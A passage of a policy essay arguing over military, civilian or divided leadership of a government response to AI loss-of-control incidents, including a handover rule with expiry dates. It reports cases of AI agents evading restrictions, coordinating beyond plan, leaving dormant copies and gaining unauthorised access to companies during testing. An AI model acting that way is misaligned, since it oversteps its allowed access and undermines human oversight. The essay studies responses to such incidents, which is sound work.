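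The military has trained people on call, and an officer can order a team to work through the night or stay for a month. It also has communications that do not depend on the public internet, which would matter if the agents were reading the power operator's email. Players in the exercises run by Smith and colleagues thought the country would need secure communications and backup systems in a large attack. The NSA may already be watching the foreign service that rented the servers, and Cyber Command can act against machines abroad. If one body led both the intelligence work and the operation, agencies would spend less time explaining evidence to each other.

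A civilian lead agency could borrow most of this. Supporters of a military lead can reply that borrowing is slow because the Pentagon has no deadline for answering requests, and that commanders who are only lending specialists may keep the best ones. Both points are fair, but a faster request procedure would reduce the delay without changing who leads.

### The case for a civilian lead

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, proposes making the Commerce Department's CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group. CNAS points out that a few companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. RAND's players noticed the same problem, and added that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information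 about the AI's behaviour.

Whoever leads needs companies to cooperate, and a developer may have to admit that it has lost control of its own agents. To make this easier, the EU's code of practice for AI developers states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer would probably report sooner to a civilian regulator under such a rule than to a military headquarters that might treat the report as evidence of an attack.

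Most of the remedies are also technical or regulatory, such as fixing the flaw, cancelling stolen credentials or changing how a developer tests its models. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to make improvements. Ortega models this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Civilian agencies enforce those rules, so treating AI as a threat to national security does not by itself imply a military lead.

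Civilian action is also easier to check. A judge can refuse a warrant for the rented servers, and outside researchers can test a published explanation of the blackout. Judges and researchers would have much less to examine in a secret military operation.

The practical case for civilian leadership has weakened since CNAS made its proposal, because CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CNAS expects voluntary information sharing to become inadequate, and says companies lack the expertise and commercial incentives to manage risks to the whole country. A civilian lead would still need the power to demand logs and, if a hostile service were operating abroad, help from defence bodies.

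### The case for dividing the lead

Under divided leadership, civilians run containment and recovery throughout. A defence body takes charge only of the work against a foreign actor, and only after a written handover that the government can reverse. In the power case, CISA would keep helping the operator while Cyber Command dealt with a foreign service's servers.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, says responsibilities should reflect each organisation's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. The report excludes military uses of AI, but the same principle would support divided leadership. The operator would remain responsible for the power network, the developer for the model and Cyber Command for operations abroad.

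American policy already divides some preventive work by type of system. The Congressional Research Service lists separate tasks under Executive Order 14409 for national security systems, Pentagon systems and civilian systems. This division is easier to apply on the first day of an emergency than one based on who sent the AI agents.

When leadership is divided, the agents can also move from one organization's area of responsibility into the other's. Cyber Command and CISA might disagree about when to remove them, as federal and state commanders could, or each might wait for the other to act. Someone senior to both has to settle such disputes quickly.

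Cilluffo and Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, argue in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026) that clear objectives, authority and accountability matter more than the choice between an AI czar, an AI Force and existing agencies. Their point applies to military, civilian and divided leadership, although the choice of agency does affect which laws apply and who sees the evidence.

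### What published plans say about roles

Early plans focused on giving the government more warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a federal unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, alert national security advisers in an emergency, and coordinate other agencies without commanding them. It also recommended regular drills, a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies, and "red lines" that would activate response plans.

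In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare for rapid containment, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also recommend better coordination among developers, AI safety institutes and "relevant government departments", but do not specify in their main recommendations which department would lead. Ortega likewise refers only to "a government agency". His scheme covers only models that companies have released to the public, so it could miss agents that escape during a developer's own tests.

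*AI Security Policy*, by the non-profit The Future Society, says that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and sums up this gap as "reporting is not response". The White House task force could fill part of the gap, as it has to report within 120 days on the federal government's responsibility for AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

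Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right response depends on how hard it would be to regain control. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless and governments have to prevent the loss of control, for example by fitting energy systems with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. If it would be extremely hard but possible, governments need plans to contain the system and then remove the threat. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes "bounded" losses of control, which people might contain with great difficulty, from "strict" ones, which are permanent.

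Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases by cause:

| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Systems interact too fast for people to supervise, or society depends on AI too much to switch it off | An AI system intentionally undermines human control |
| Main response | Automatic "circuit-breakers" that are quick to reset, like a halt in stock trading | Deliberate, gradually stronger measures |
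| Authority needed | Rules and equipment that are ready in advance | Authorisation at national security level |
| Most extreme measure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure |

"Adversarial" here describes the AI's behaviour and does not mean that a foreign state sent it. Authorisation at national security level does not have to mean that the military leads, since a president could authorise civilian officials to disconnect a data centre.

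The framework does not cover detection or verification, so it does not explain how officials would tell the two kinds apart. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had features of both, because they evaded restrictions and coordinated in ways their developer had not planned. In the power case, the operator could install circuit-breakers before any incident, but officials would have to judge what the agents were doing before taking the more drastic steps.

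### China's emergency plan

China has added AI risks to its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems to provide early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

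Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply those four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Officials can start from a familiar procedure without first deciding whether a foreign enemy is involved, which helps when the cause is unknown.

The plan's formal arrangements are stronger than its technical detail. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped, and say that existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The plan also offers little evidence about civilian control in a democracy, because the Communist Party directs both the army and the civilian agencies. The law lets the army join emergency work on orders from the government and the Central Military Commission.

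### Speed

Supporters of a military lead tend to assume that an incident will move too fast for civilian agencies. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Neither a general nor a CISA official could respond to those in time, so they are a reason to use automatic circuit-breakers rather than to prefer military or civilian leadership.

In slower incidents, trained people on call can make a real difference, as the National Guard did in Saint Paul, but the Guard was supporting a civilian-led response. Military leadership would not obviously have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in the Hugging Face intrusion. The evidence so far is stronger for fast military help than for military leadership.

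### How often the cause is foreign

The recent evidence is mixed. Britain's cyber agency linked about 75% of its recent infrastructure incidents to hostile states. But Cilluffo and Sellers report that Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing, after similar disclosures by other developers. Neither set of incidents is a fair sample of AI emergencies, because the British figure includes ordinary hacking and the accidents are only those that companies found and disclosed.

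The best starting point also depends on how much time each wrong choice would lose. Suppose a civilian lead loses 12 hours when a foreign state is responsible, and a military lead loses 24 hours when no foreign state is involved. Starting with the military is then faster on average only if foreign states are responsible for more than 24/(12 + 24), or two-thirds, of such incidents.

If the intelligence agencies worked beside the civilians from the first hour and cut the civilian delay to 4 hours, the foreign share would have to exceed 24/28, or about 86%, for a military lead to be faster. Britain's 75% falls between the two thresholds. These delays are illustrative, but they show why the two sides could agree on how often attacks are foreign and still disagree about who should lead.

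### Scarce skill

CISA's loss of staff is a serious argument against relying on it. But the Pentagon and the NSA are short of specialists too, so giving either of them the lead would not necessarily bring in people who understood the agents.

ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a reserve of security-cleared experts from companies and universities whom the government could call up at short notice in a crisis. ARI, an advocacy group, designed its proposals for the Pentagon and parts of the intelligence community, which suggests that these bodies also lack people. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues more broadly that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee major AI trends. A reserve could help a civilian-led response just as much, provided CISA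 could call on it.

### Whether the military gives the lead back

Hawaii's governor handed his powers to the army on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Martial law lasted until October 1944, well after the Battle of Midway had made an invasion unlikely. The Supreme Court later ruled that the army had no authority to try civilians in military courts there. The shared commander for Cyber Command and the NSA is a milder example of an arrangement that was meant to be temporary but lasted.

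The Covid vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed went better. The Pentagon and the health department ran it together under a written agreement, and the health department took over when the agreement expired at the end of 2021. These cases are too few and too different to prove that expiry dates work, but they give good reason not to rely on goodwill to end a military lead.

### What a handover rule needs

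A rule for the power case could look like this:

| Element | What the rule says | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Specific facts justify the handover | A second source confirms that a foreign officer controls the agents abroad |
| Named decision-maker | The president decides, or one named deputy if the president is unavailable | The order moves only the work against the foreign servers |
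| Expiry date | The order ends after 72 hours unless the decision-maker renews it with written reasons | Cyber Command's lead ends on Thursday unless the president extends it |
| Review | New evidence about the cause starts a review within 12 hours | A developer finds the operator's stolen credentials in its own agents' files |
| Route back | A civilian deputy follows the work throughout and can take over | The FBI takes over the investigation of the remaining servers |

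Severity alone should not trigger a handover to military leadership, because a long blackout is weak evidence of who caused it. If there are too few specialists, the military should provide support rather than take the lead. Cilluffo and Sellers argue that uncertainty should not automatically permit developers to continue dangerous work. A handover rule could apply the same principle to attribution, keeping civilians in the lead while the evidence of who is responsible is unclear.

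An expiry date for the military's lead is risky if it also ends containment. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system may leave dormant copies behind, so relaxing containment before removing the threat can force responders to start over. The order should therefore end the military's lead on a fixed date but keep useful measures, such as server disconnections, in place under civilian authority.

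A rule under which officials considered attribution only at the start would have failed in RAND's exercises, where the rogue agents were discovered a week later. The agency that made the first judgement should not review that judgement alone, because it has a reason to defend it. The FBI could lead the review, with access to the intelligence and help from an engineer at the model's developer.

Civilians can take leadership back from the military only if they stay involved after the handover. If CISA moves its few specialists to other incidents, nobody there will know enough to take over again. CISA would need a shared log of every action, someone at the daily briefings, and money to hire contractors before the military leaves.

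A president could put all of this in a directive, but could also suspend the directive during an emergency. Congress could make the rule harder to ignore by passing it as a statute and requiring notice of each handover within 48 hours, the deadline that already applies to sensitive military cyber operations.
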